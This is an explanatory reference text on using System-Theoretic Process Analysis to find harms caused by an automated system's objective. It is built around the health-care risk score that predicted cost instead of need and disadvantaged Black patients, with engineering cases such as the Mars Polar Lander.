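# Identifying Hazards When an AI System's Objective, Not a Broken Part, Causes the Harm

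## How a system can cause harm when no part of it has failed

In hazard analysis, a part of safety engineering, people look for ways a system could cause harm before it does. Engineers developed the classic methods for machinery, where harm usually starts when something breaks, such as a valve sticking or a weld cracking. Automated decision systems can hurt people even when the software runs as written and the data arrive intact. In these cases, the harm comes from the objective, which is whatever the system pursues by design, such as a formula, a training label, a performance target or an instruction. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that does not start from a broken part, so analysts can use it to look for this kind of harm.

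### A risk score that predicted cost accurately

Hospitals and insurers in the United States run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to rank patients. By industry estimates, these tools covered roughly 200 million people a year in the late 2010s. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the largest in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, 2019). They had access that outsiders rarely get to the tool's scores, inputs and training objective, along with the patients' later medical records.

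The study's main sample came from one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. It included 6,079 insured primary care patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, observed over about 100,000 patient-years. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the programme. For scores above the 55th percentile, the patient's primary care doctor received background information and a prompt to consider enrolment.

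The software used the age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs in the previous year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical spending over the following year. It did not use race. Cost served as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the outcome people want, which here was help for those who most needed it.

The researchers tested the score for calibration. If R is the score and Y is some quantity of interest, the score treats the two groups alike when

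E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

that is, when Black and White patients with the same score turn out, on average, to have the same Y. With the following year's cost as Y, the equation roughly holds. At the median score Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995; in the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who looked only at cost would have passed the software. With illness as Y, the equation fails badly. At the 97th percentile Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a gap of 26.3%. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more severe anaemia at the same score, which makes the gap hard to put down to how doctors record diagnoses.

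Differences in spending explain how both results can be true. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated an average of $1,801 less in costs per year, or $1,144 less when Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same specific illnesses. The researchers point to obstacles that insurance does not remove, such as transport and the demands of work and child care. They also point to how the health system treats Black patients, including doctors' biased perceptions, and to patients' distrust after past abuses. Their data do not show how much each cause contributes to the $1,801 difference.

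Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped. Suppose, as a simplification, that each extra chronic condition adds b dollars to a patient's expected cost, and that Black patients' expected costs are d dollars lower than White patients' at any given number of conditions. At the same expected cost, Black patients then have d/b more conditions than White patients. This gap doesn't depend on prediction error, so even a perfect forecast of cost would leave it unchanged. The argument also holds if the relation between illness and cost isn't linear, as long as sicker patients cost more.

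To see how this affected admissions, the researchers ran a simulation that swapped healthier White patients above the 97th percentile for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the group above that cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation measures the gap by a count of chronic conditions and does not forecast what a better score would achieve. Doctors did little to correct the ranking. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, while a random draw from each score band at the same enrolment rates would have given 18.3%, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

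No one had made an obvious mistake. The programmes exist partly to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it also judged them by how well they predicted cost. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) attributes the case to poor risk perception, because the developers worried about bias but did not see that their choice of proxy was hiding it. After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. It then began working with the researchers on a different training label, which reduced the gap.

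### What later work found

The scores are now more than a decade old, so the case is best read as history, but later studies have mostly supported its findings. *Disparities in Health Care Spending and Utilization* (2022) found the spending gap well beyond a single hospital. It covered nearly 2 million enrollees in three states in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Spending on Black enrollees was lower after adjustment for individual differences, even among patients of the same doctors and institutions. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found a similar bias without relying on one company's software, by training care-management models on a nationally representative public survey. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) applied a different statistical measure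 and again found a difference between Black and White patients in the high-risk group when risk was defined by cost, but no detectable difference when it was defined by chronic conditions.

The programme itself may change how ill its patients become and how much their care costs, which complicates the audit. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) re-analysed the audit data and found that the cost proxy's false positive and false negative rates differ substantially between enrolled and unenrolled patients. It also concludes that the original main results are probably unaffected, because Obermeyer and colleagues had checked for this.

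Other work questions whether the neediest patients gain most from the programme, an assumption that remains even if illness replaces cost as the basis for selection. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) reports that Medicaid programmes still typically select patients by predicted cost or predicted hospital use. In its study of 9,266 high-risk patients in Washington State, some clinics switched to ranking patients by how much the programme would probably help them. Emergency visits and hospital stays fell by 92.4 per 1,000 member-months relative to clinics that kept the old ranking. The clinics were not randomly assigned, and several of the authors work for the company that delivered the care, so the size of the effect deserves some caution. Still, the result suggests that need for care was also only a proxy for benefit,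 though a closer one than cost.

### Reliability and safety

A component fails when it does not do what its specification says it should, and reliability is the absence of such failures over time. In *Safety-III* (2026), Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who developed the accident theory behind STPA, defines safety as freedom from losses that the stakeholders find unacceptable. Safety therefore depends on context. A reliable gun is safe when someone fires it in an empty desert, pointing it away from themselves, but not when they fire it in a crowded shopping mall, although it is just as reliable there. Leveson also asserts that most major accidents happen while a system is running with high reliability. The essay gives no count to support "most", but the weaker claim that high reliability does not rule out accidents is enough here.

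Adding information that improves a model's forecast of spending can make the model worse at identifying patients who will become ill. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models on a synthetic version of the hospital data to predict future cost. One used all 150 available inputs. The other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. Extra inputs normally help a model predict its label, so the larger model should be better at predicting cost. Yet at every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have three or more chronic diseases, and it enrolled more Black patients.

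Systems caused harm without any part failing long before machine learning. A standard example, retold in Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook on STPA, is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. The lander was to slow its final descent with engines, which its software had to shut down as soon as the legs touched the ground. Sensitive sensors on the legs signalled touchdown, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded, well before landing. Engineers expected these false signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. Leveson and Thomas suggest this was because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage, though its programmers started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software registered a touchdown and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

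Leveson and Thomas then ask which component failed. It is hard to name one, because the sensors behaved as sensors of that type do, the software followed its requirements, and the engines shut down on command.

### What failure-based methods take as input

Two of the most widely used methods of hazard analysis cannot begin without an answer to that question. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the parts of a system, the ways each part can fail, and what each failure would do. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of failures, joined by AND and OR, that could produce it. Both methods suit accidents like the one Leveson and Thomas describe, in which moisture gets into a storage tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments injure people nearby. Thicker metal or a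 barrier around the tank would break that chain of events.

According to Leveson and Thomas, methods that split a system up like this describe the whole accurately only if the parts operate independently, they behave in the system as they do alone, there are no feedback loops, and the analyst can study interactions a pair at a time. Assigning probabilities also requires that failures occur at random. Software failures do not, since a flawed program gives the same wrong result whenever the same conditions recur. Leveson and Thomas concede that the conditions hold, or nearly hold, for the electromechanical systems the methods were developed alongside. They are promoting a rival method, though, and a defender of FMEA might draw the limits less tightly.

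Here is roughly what an FMEA of the health-care risk score would contain.

| Part | Way it can fail | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims data | Recent claims missing | Score too low for a newly ill patient |
| Prediction model | Software error corrupts the cost forecast | Patients in the wrong order |
| Threshold check | Wrong percentile in use | Too many or too few automatic referrals |
| Prompt to the doctor | Message does not arrive | Doctor never considers the patient |

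Each row is useful, but an engineer could fix every failure listed without reducing the disparity. A row that captured the cause of the disparity would have to read "prediction model; forecasts cost correctly", which is not a failure. The analyst identifies failures by comparing the system's behaviour with its specification, so the analysis cannot reveal an error in the specification itself.

A fault tree comes closer, because the analyst can put "very ill patient left out of the programme" at the top. The notation allows a branch for "cost is a poor stand-in for need", but nothing in the procedure prompts the analyst to add it, so an analyst who does is relying on knowledge of health care. The branch also differs from the others, which are events with small probabilities, because the choice of cost is a standing condition with a probability of one.

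The usual measures of model quality also miss this kind of harm. Kroll and colleagues class benchmark scores, including scores for fairness and alignment, as properties of a component, necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety. The cost forecast, for example, passed a calibration test across racial groups. When a label is wrong, every test that uses it has the same error. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that bias from a mismeasured proxy is harder to detect than other forms of algorithmic bias.

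### Accidents as a problem of control

Leveson's alternative theory of how accidents happen, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of control. An accident occurs because nothing kept the behaviour of the whole system within safe limits, and a broken part is only one possible reason for that. For example, if every airline chose its own best schedule and route, a great many aircraft might try to land at Heathrow at 5 p.m., even if each flight plan were sensible and each aircraft in perfect order. Safe separation is a property of the traffic as a whole, so someone has to control it at that level. Air traffic controllers do this, sometimes by giving a particular flight a worse route.

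In STAMP, a loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. Injury and death are the traditional examples, but stakeholders may also name a wrongful denial of a benefit or unequal treatment. A hazard is a state of the system that, in worst-case surroundings, will lead to a loss. For a nuclear power plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard. Whether it kills anyone depends partly on the wind, which engineers can't control, so the definition assumes the worst case and lets the analyst concentrate on the release. Hazards are also distinct from their causes, such as "brake failure" or "the training label is cost". In the risk-score case, the hazard would be something like "severely ill patients remain outside the programme while healthier patients hold its places". Each hazard can be restated as a safety constraint, a condition that the system or a controller must satisfy to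 avoid the hazard.

A controller is a person, organisation or algorithm that acts on a process to keep it within limits. In Leveson and Thomas's worked example of an aircraft's wheel brakes, one controller is an electronic brake unit. Its control actions are the commands it sends, such as a command to pulse the brakes. Feedback is the information it receives from the process, such as the speed of the wheels. The unit uses feedback to maintain a process model, which is its picture of the process, in this case whether the aircraft is skidding. The control algorithm is the rule the controller uses to choose its actions, such as "if the aircraft is skidding, pulse the brakes". The same terms apply to people, although a pilot's process model is usually called a mental model and the control algorithm is called operating procedures.

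A system can cause damage by giving its users too little feedback. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, though the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator did not reproduce the dip, so the pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. Changing the simulator's software so that the pilots could feel the stop was a better remedy than fitting stronger pedals, because it addressed the cause.

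Controllers are usually arranged in a hierarchy. For example, air traffic control instructs the pilots, and the pilots command the brake unit. A control structure is a map of all these controllers, processes, control actions and feedback. It shows who can act on what, without implying that anyone obeys or that any feedback is accurate.

STPA applies the theory in four steps. First, the analyst defines the losses and hazards, and derives safety constraints from the hazards. Second, the analyst draws the control structure. Third, the analyst identifies unsafe control actions, which lead to a hazard in a stated context by being given, withheld, mistimed, or held too long or too briefly. Fourth, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action or a hazard could come about. Leveson and Thomas say STPA has found more than the older methods in every comparison so far.

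### Broken parts, unsafe interactions and wrong objectives

STAMP covers every kind of cause, and its literature tends to contrast component failures with all other causes. For AI systems, it is useful to divide those other causes further, because an unsafe interaction between working parts needs a different repair from a wrong objective.

A broken part is the familiar cause of harm. In 2013, two lithium-ion batteries on aircraft malfunctioned within two weeks, although the manufacturer had estimated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Harm can also occur when each part works as intended but the parts interact unsafely. A rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the ferry's movement triggered the devices, and the disabled cars blocked the decks until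 tow trucks came. A third cause is a wrong objective, where the system does what its designers specified, but the specification omits something that people need from the system.

Imagining a perfect repair helps to sort cases by showing whether the harm would remain. On Leveson and Thomas's account, the Mars Polar Lander's engines would have kept burning until it landed if the touchdown signal had been clean. Everyone agreed on what the software was meant to detect, so the lander belongs in the same group as the ferry. Sicker patients would still lose their places even if the risk score used flawless claims data and made a flawless forecast.

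Real accidents do not always fit one category. In the battery incident, fans were supposed to clear the smoke through valves, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the valve control system, so a broken part set off an unsafe interaction. A US Navy case falls between an unsafe interaction and a faulty objective. During a planned test, a pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. Apparently nobody involved knew that the software would substitute a better-placed missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood in the way of the dummy, so the software fired a live missile. One can read this as a clash between a test procedure and a weapon system that each made sense alone, or as a fault in the objective, since the software was built to find a clear shot when the pilot wanted a harmless one.

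## Defining the losses and mapping who controls what

To judge that an objective is wrong, an analyst has to compare it with a separate standard. In the first step of STPA, the analyst writes that standard down as a list of losses, before studying how the system works. In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, which should include the people who chose the objective. An error in either step affects the rest of the analysis, since the analyst has to trace every later finding back to a loss on the list.

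### Where the losses come from

Leveson and Thomas suggest starting with the stakeholders, such as the system's users, producers, customers and operators. The analyst asks them what they value and what their goals are, then turns each answer into a loss. "Human life" becomes "loss of life", and "providing transport" becomes "loss of transport". A loss should not mention a component or a cause, and the analyst should record any loss that the analysis deliberately leaves out.

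The question about goals can lead an analyst to list failure to meet the system's objective as a loss. The handbook's sample losses include "loss of mission", and its sample hazards include a drone that does not complete its surveillance mission. That works when nobody disputes the mission. The health-care risk score's mission was to forecast cost, so an analyst following the same pattern might write "inaccurate cost forecasts" as the loss. The table shows that version next to one based on what patients value. The risk-score analysis here and below is this reference's own illustration, not a published STPA.

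| | Losses copied from the objective | Losses based on what patients value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | Inaccurate cost forecasts | L-1: Patients with serious needs go without extra care. L-2: Unequal treatment |
| Hazard | Forecasts differ from what patients go on to cost | H-1: The programme allots places by a ranking that departs from medical need [L-1, L-2] |
| Safety constraint | Forecasts must match what patients go on to cost | SC-1: The programme must allot places in line with medical need [H-1] |
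| Result for the audited score | Roughly satisfied for Black and White patients alike | Violated, because Black patients were sicker at the same score |

An analyst who started from "inaccurate cost forecasts" could carry out all four steps correctly and still approve the software. Suppose the analyst notices along the way that a low score leaves a very ill patient without help. That finding doesn't trace to any hazard on the list. Leveson and Thomas treat such a finding as a sign that a hazard may be missing, and they tell the analyst to consider adding one. The mistake can therefore be corrected, but only if someone notices a harm that the list gave them no reason to look for.

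One safeguard is to word each loss so that someone who has never heard of the software would understand it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a study of how people could lose control of AI systems, similarly defines losses as real-world outcomes.

The list also depends on whom the analyst asks. Leveson and Thomas say that management, government regulations or customers may define the losses. The customers for the risk score were health systems and insurers, and for them a programme that fails to save money is a loss. An analyst who consulted only them could list "inaccurate cost forecasts" in good faith. The handbook counts a loss if any stakeholder finds it unacceptable, which allows for patients' losses, but its examples of stakeholders do not include people whom a system merely acts upon. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial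 Intelligence*, a chapter that applies Leveson's work to AI, concludes more directly that vulnerable people should be included in the process. Failure to save money can stay on the list as a third loss. Stakeholders may then rank the losses, but the method has no rule for settling a disagreement between an insurer and a patient.

### Is unequal treatment a safety problem?

Few people would object to L-1, since a patient who goes without care may become sicker. L-2 is more contentious. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) take their baseline definition of safety from safety science and industrial standards: freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that researchers and governments have since extended the word to new kinds of harm, including algorithmic bias and human extinction, and to milder harms,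 such as diminished emotional wellbeing. By the baseline definition, L-2 is one of the new kinds of harm.

Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the change is progress, but they report sharper criticism from others. John Tasioulas, who directs an AI ethics institute at Oxford, objected that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared the trend to making the US workplace safety regulator responsible for discrimination as well. The fear is partly that the field will take on too much, and partly that the concept will become too broad to be useful. Fearnley and Habli agree that the second could happen if everything is treated as a safety issue, but they think a strictly traditional definition may miss serious harms.

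STPA's definition of loss partly answers this objection. A loss is whatever stakeholders find unacceptable, and Leveson and Thomas say that analysts draw the control structure and look for unsafe control actions the same way for safety, security or privacy. Someone who wants to keep "safety" for injury and damage can call the study of L-2 a fairness analysis and change nothing else. A written list of losses also shows readers what the analysts meant by "safe", which Fearnley and Habli ask researchers and policymakers to make explicit. The baseline is also open to dispute. Leveson acknowledges that some fields and countries define safety as an acceptable risk of a specific loss, but treats the stakeholder-based definition as the primary one in safety engineering.

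The worry about overload is harder to dismiss. If any loss to any stakeholder may go on the list, the definition doesn't limit the list's length, and the handbook's own examples even include loss of customer satisfaction. The handbook's advice to group hazards when there are more than about seven to ten helps a little, but somebody still has to decide which losses to leave out.

### From losses to hazards and constraints

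Leveson and Thomas also require a hazard to be a state that people want to prevent. "Aircraft in flight" can lead to a crash, but it is not a hazard because an airline has to fly its aircraft. For the same reason, "the programme turns some patients away" is not a hazard as long as places are limited.

H-1 meets this condition. It should also describe the system as a whole. Its mention of a ranking comes close to naming the software, but the wording would apply equally if a panel of nurses ranked the patients. An analyst who instead wrote "the software predicts the wrong label" might never examine the score thresholds or the doctors' decisions. In the worst-case surroundings, a poor ranking does harm because places are scarce and doctors mostly follow the ranking. It would do little harm if every patient who needed a place could have one.

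Using "need" as the standard in H-1 is a choice. The clinics that Sheth and colleagues studied ranked patients by how much the programme would probably help them, and stakeholders who prefer that standard would write a different hazard. H-1 also does not cover every route to L-2. A programme could rank patients perfectly by need and then invite fewer of the Black patients near the top, so a fuller analysis would require another hazard for invitations.

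A hazard should also be something that people inside the system can control, so the analyst has to decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas include the parts that the system's designers have some control over. If the designers are a software company, that could limit the system to the software. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes whatever the stakeholders partly control, which would add the hospital's thresholds and referrals.

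Dobbe's example of predictive policing, in which software forecasts crime, is a reason to draw the boundary wide. Even if a model's outputs satisfy a fairness metric, officers may still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police. If developers retrain the model on those arrests, they build the bias back in. Dobbe therefore suggests including both the setting the data come from and the setting where people use the tool. For the risk score, that means asking how patients come to have insurance claims. A hospital has limited control over a patient's transport or working hours, but it can decide whether to treat claims as a measure of need.

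SC-1 in the table simply inverts H-1. A second kind of constraint says what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson's book on STAMP, has an example of both from the public water system in Ontario, where the hazard is that people are exposed to *E. coli* or other contaminants. One constraint is that water quality must not be compromised. The other is that, if it is compromised, public health measures must reduce the risk of exposure. The equivalent for the risk score would be:

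SC-2: If the ranking departs from medical need, someone must detect this and offer help to the patients it passed over [H-1].

In the real case, outside researchers detected the problem. Neither SC-1 nor SC-2 specifies a way to meet it, such as training the model on chronic conditions. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a solution this early because doing so can rule out better ones.

Analysts can also split a hazard into smaller ones by asking what people need to control to prevent it. For an aircraft that comes too close to objects on the ground, the answer is deceleration, acceleration and steering. For H-1, the answer would include the measure of need, the information about each patient, and the thresholds for referral, each of which is controlled by different people.

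### Drawing the people who choose the objective

A control structure maps functions, so each line on it represents a command or a piece of information, regardless of how it is transmitted. Controllers with more authority are placed higher, with control actions running down and feedback running up. Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from influence by its purpose, because a controller makes decisions to achieve a goal and usually supervises whatever is below it. For example, a pilot who declares an emergency prompts a response from air traffic control but has no authority over it.

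*Engineering a Safer World* describes two such hierarchies for a regulated industry, one for developing a system and one for operating it, with communication between them. Aircraft manufacturers, for instance, have to tell airlines what they assumed about operating conditions in their safety analysis, and the airlines report back on how the aircraft perform. If an analyst mapped only the operating hierarchy for the risk score, the choice of cost as the training label would look like a fixed property of the software, with nobody responsible for it.

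Choosing an objective is a form of control. *Engineering a Safer World* says managers can direct the level below them through detailed orders, or they can set performance objectives and let people decide how to meet them. The looser style requires managers to spell out the values behind the objective, pass them down, and collect feedback on the results. A training label is an extreme form of performance objective. An employee asked to cut costs may still notice that a very ill patient is near the bottom of the list, but a model trained to predict cost has no other basis for ranking patients.

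Here is a simplified control structure for the risk score. Some entries, such as the figures that programme managers receive, are assumptions. In a real analysis, the analyst would check them with the people involved.

| Stage | Controller | Control actions | Feedback received |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Development | Health system or insurer, as buyer | States the purpose of the software; selects a product | Accuracy at predicting cost; programme spending |
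| Development | Manufacturer's development team | Chooses the training label and inputs; approves the model | Error in the cost forecasts |
| Operation | Programme managers | Set the number of places and the score thresholds | Enrolment and spending figures |
| Operation | Scoring software | Refers patients automatically; prompts doctors | The previous year's insurance claims |
| Operation | Primary care doctor | Recommends a patient for the programme, or does not | Prompts from the software; contact with the patient |

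Leveson and Thomas use a controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. Under SC-1, the development team would be responsible for choosing a label that makes the ranking follow medical need. To do that, the team must know how ill patients are at each score, so it needs measures of health broken down by score and by group. Its row lists no such measure, and the buyer and the programme managers lack it too. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the diagram sometimes exposes this kind of flaw before the analyst has looked for any unsafe control actions.

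Some items in the diagram are also hard to classify. An automatic referral is clearly a control action, but a prompt to a doctor could count as a control action or as information. Leveson and Thomas say that misclassifying an item rarely matters much, because analysts look for faulty feedback later and will find the same problem then.

### The four conditions for control

A controller on the diagram can still be unable to do its job. *Engineering a Safer World* lists four conditions that any controller must meet, and Dobbe adapts them to AI. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a guideline for analysing machine learning systems, uses the same four.

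The goal condition requires a controller to have a goal. Leveson's example is keeping a process at a set point, as a thermostat does. The risk score meets this standard because it had a clear goal and performed well on it. Dobbe's version also requires the goal to include the safety constraints that the controller has to enforce. The risk score fails this version because nothing in its objective referred to need. Dobbe argues that this is a general weakness of objective functions, which combine many dangerous situations into a single quantity without describing any of them.

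The action condition requires that the controller can affect the process. Lack of this power does not explain the harm, because the software could refer patients, the managers could move the thresholds, and the development team could change the label. The doctors also had discretion, although their decisions barely altered the racial mix of the programme.

Observability means that the controller can find out the state of the process. The software received diagnoses and medications from claims, so it had some information about illness, but only for patients who had seen a doctor and received a diagnosis. It did not use the blood pressure readings and laboratory results that the researchers later found in the medical records. The manufacturer repeated the researchers' analysis after they got in touch, so the development team could probably have observed the gap earlier if anyone had thought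 to look.

The model condition, which requires the controller to have a model of the process, helps explain why nobody looked. The software modeled spending, and its developers apparently assumed that spending tracked illness equally well for everyone, so they had no reason to check illness separately. Dobbe adds that human controllers also need a model of how the AI behaves. A doctor who read "high risk" as "very ill" rather than "likely to be expensive" would lack one. Dobbe also argues that in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, if the process model had included what a false fraud accusation does to a family, designers could have formulated constraints to prevent that harm.

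The repair depends on which controller the analyst tests. Testing the software alone naturally leads to a better input or a better label, while testing the development team leads to a requirement that the team check the label against health, which would still apply to the next product.

### Mapping a welfare tool from its public record

Building the risk-score diagram takes inside knowledge of an organisation, and outsiders often have only what it publishes. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines how much they can learn from that information. The study looked at an unnamed Dutch city with an algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms a government uses. One entry was Avola, a program that applies the written rules of welfare law to an applicant's data and advises a caseworker on whether the applicant is eligible.

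Eight people took part in the study: four municipal employees, two staff from the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between residents and the city, and two from civil society organisations. Six of them attended one of two three-hour mapping workshops, one for municipal staff and one for the others. The researchers handed out a large printed map, drafted mainly from the register, and a worksheet of eleven questions. Participants marked up the map alone for 40 minutes and then compared notes for another 40. The researchers merged the six maps into one and did the STPA themselves.

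Each group filled in different gaps. Municipal staff explained that the city's aldermen had commissioned both Avola and the register, and that they approved or rejected such systems before use. This added the aldermen to the map as controllers. Civil society staff added complaint routes missing from the register, including the data protection authority and the civil courts. They also asked who had carried out the risk assessments, since the register showed only that these existed.

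De Troya and colleagues list three losses: denial of benefits, deterioration of the system's performance, and inability to contest a decision. They conclude that the register alone would not have revealed the hazards that could lead to these losses. For example, the register describes the caseworker as making the final decision, but a civil society participant pointed out that it cannot convey the conditions caseworkers work under. The researchers suggest that caseworkers may be short of time and may have to justify any departure from Avola's advice to quality assurance staff. If so, a caseworker might approve a wrong recommendation, and an eligible person would lose benefits. Complaints might not help, because the city may handle them one at a time and never notice a pattern.

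These are possible routes to harm, and the study found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's fundamental rights. Some of the findings also came from outside the workshops. Earlier research had suggested that caseworkers may trust software too readily, and a central finding about errors comes from an internal impact assessment that the city shared with the researchers. When asked how it measured Avola's errors, the city had answered that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. The role of the aldermen is a better example of what the researchers learned from participants.

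"Deterioration of the system's performance" has the same problem as "inaccurate cost forecasts". Leveson and Thomas allow a loss of performance to count as a loss, but deterioration is measured against what Avola does now, on the assumption that this is what it should do. If the programmers had misread the law, Avola could apply the wrong rule for years without its performance deteriorating.

The ombudsman's staff had doubts about the exercise. They added the least to the map, and one described their own work as "more about the human interest" than about systems. The other observed that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. De Troya and colleagues accept the criticism and say that system maps are unlikely to address affected citizens' concerns. Still, an ombudsman participant suggested that personal data might be out of date, and the researchers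 started their caseworker scenario from that possibility.

Both Dobbe and de Troya et al. stress that drawing a control structure is also a political act, because it sets down who has authority and whose concerns count. Neither welfare applicants nor Avola's developers took part in the Dutch study, so its control structure describes both groups from other people's accounts.

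## Finding unsafe control actions, including the choice of objective

A control structure sets out the control actions each controller can take. In the third step of STPA, the analyst goes through these actions one at a time and works out when each would be dangerous. Leveson and Thomas define an unsafe control action as one that, in a particular context and worst-case environment, will lead to a hazard. At this stage the analyst records only what the controller does, leaving the reasons for the fourth step.

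### Four types, five parts

Leveson and Thomas demonstrate the step on an aircraft's electronic brake unit. Pilots arm the unit's automatic mode before landing so that the aircraft brakes by itself. A brake command can be unsafe in four ways.

| Type | Example for the brake command |
| --- | --- |
| Not providing the action | The armed unit does not brake during the landing roll |
| Providing the action | The unit brakes during a normal takeoff |
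| Providing it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The unit starts braking too many seconds after touchdown |
| Stopping it too soon or applying it too long | The unit stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

"Providing the action" also covers commands of the wrong size or direction, such as braking too weakly on landing, or braking harder on one side so that the aircraft swerves. Duration matters only for actions that continue over time. If the designers had built separate "start braking" and "stop braking" commands, the last entry in the table would become a stop command that comes too early, which the analyst would find under timing. The types also apply to people. A crew provides an unsafe control action if it switches off a working brake unit when the aircraft needs the unit's anti-skid function.

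A well-formed entry has five parts: the controller, the type, the control action, the context and a link to at least one hazard. In "the brake unit provides the brake command during a normal takeoff [H-4.3]", the context is "during a normal takeoff", and H-4.3 is the hazard of slowing down after the aircraft has passed the speed at which the crew must commit to taking off. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023) uses the same form for a car's computer that commands a shift into park while the car is moving.

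Most of the difficulty is in specifying the context. Whether braking is safe depends on when it happens, and engineers would leave out any command that was always unsafe. Leveson and Thomas warn against writing an outcome where the context belongs, as in "the brake unit provides the brake command resulting in a collision". The statement may be true, but an engineer can't build a rule from it, because the unit has to brake or not before the collision happens. For the health-care risk score, the equivalent mistake would be "the software flags patients, resulting in unequal treatment".

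Another common mistake is to write a belief as the context, as in "when the brake unit incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing". The belief is a possible cause of the unsafe action, but braking during takeoff is dangerous regardless of what the unit believes. This mistake is easy to make with the risk score, because "the developer sets cost as the target, believing that it tracks need" is probably close to what happened. But an entry about that belief would miss a developer who created the same hazard by choosing cost to save money, knowing that it didn't track need.

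Leveson and Thomas argue that analysts should keep an entry even when a safeguard exists, because in the worst case the safeguard does not work or is not enough. A brake unit that fails to command braking therefore stays on the list, even though the aircraft has a separate manual braking system. With the risk score, the obvious safeguard is the doctor, who can recommend a patient whom the software has overlooked. In the audited programme that safeguard did little, so an analyst who relied on it would have dropped the most important entry.

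### What "provably complete" covers

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete", meaning that no other category of unsafe control action exists. In any given context, a controller either gives a command or does not. If not giving the command leads to a hazard, the entry belongs under "not providing". If giving it leads to a hazard, then either the command was unsafe in that context regardless of timing, or it could have been safe if it had started at a different time or lasted for a different length of time. This argument uses no facts about the controller, so it applies to brake units and hospital managers alike, but it cannot show that an analyst has found the unsafe control actions of a particular brake unit or manager.

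The four types also don't cover every route to a hazard. *An STPA Primer* (2013), an earlier tutorial on the method, mentions a fifth, in which a controller gives the right command but nothing carries it out. The tutorial leaves this case to the next step, which is reasonable because the command itself was safe.

Thinking of the right contexts is harder. In the same tutorial, John Thomas, Leveson's co-author on the handbook, describes a way to search for them. The analyst lists the conditions that matter to a control action, writes down every combination, and judges each one. For a command to open a train's doors, the conditions are whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, and whether the train is at a platform. Opening the doors is hazardous while the train is moving. It is also hazardous when the train is stopped away from a platform, unless there is an emergency. In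 an emergency on a stopped train, the doors can be opened safely, but opening them late is hazardous. The search also exposes a conflict when there is a fire on a moving train. Passengers are trapped if the doors stay closed but may fall if they open, so the designers need another way out, such as a passage to the next carriage.

When the method's developers applied this procedure to their own earlier tables, which they had relied on experts to check, they "invariably found missing entries". According to *An STPA Primer*, the procedure finds every unsafe control action for the conditions considered, but engineers can still miss some by leaving out an important condition or, more likely, by misjudging a combination. Misjudgement does seem the more likely error for train doors, where the conditions are almost obvious from the hazards. For the risk score, the more likely error is probably leaving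 out a condition. Almost anyone would judge a cost target unsafe for allotting care once "spending differs from need between groups" was written down as a condition, but the score's developers apparently never thought of it.

The result depends on the list of losses too. The train example has three hazards: doors that close on a person, doors that open when the train is moving or outside a station, and passengers who cannot get out in an emergency. Under that list, keeping the doors shut when the train stops at a platform is "not hazardous" unless someone is caught in a door or there is an emergency. *An STPA Primer* acknowledges that this would change if inconvenience to passengers counted as a loss. Similarly, an analyst whose only loss was "inaccurate cost forecasts" would judge the cost target not hazardous. According to the tutorial, nobody can prove a list of hazards complete, because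 no mathematical model describes the whole system and how it will operate.

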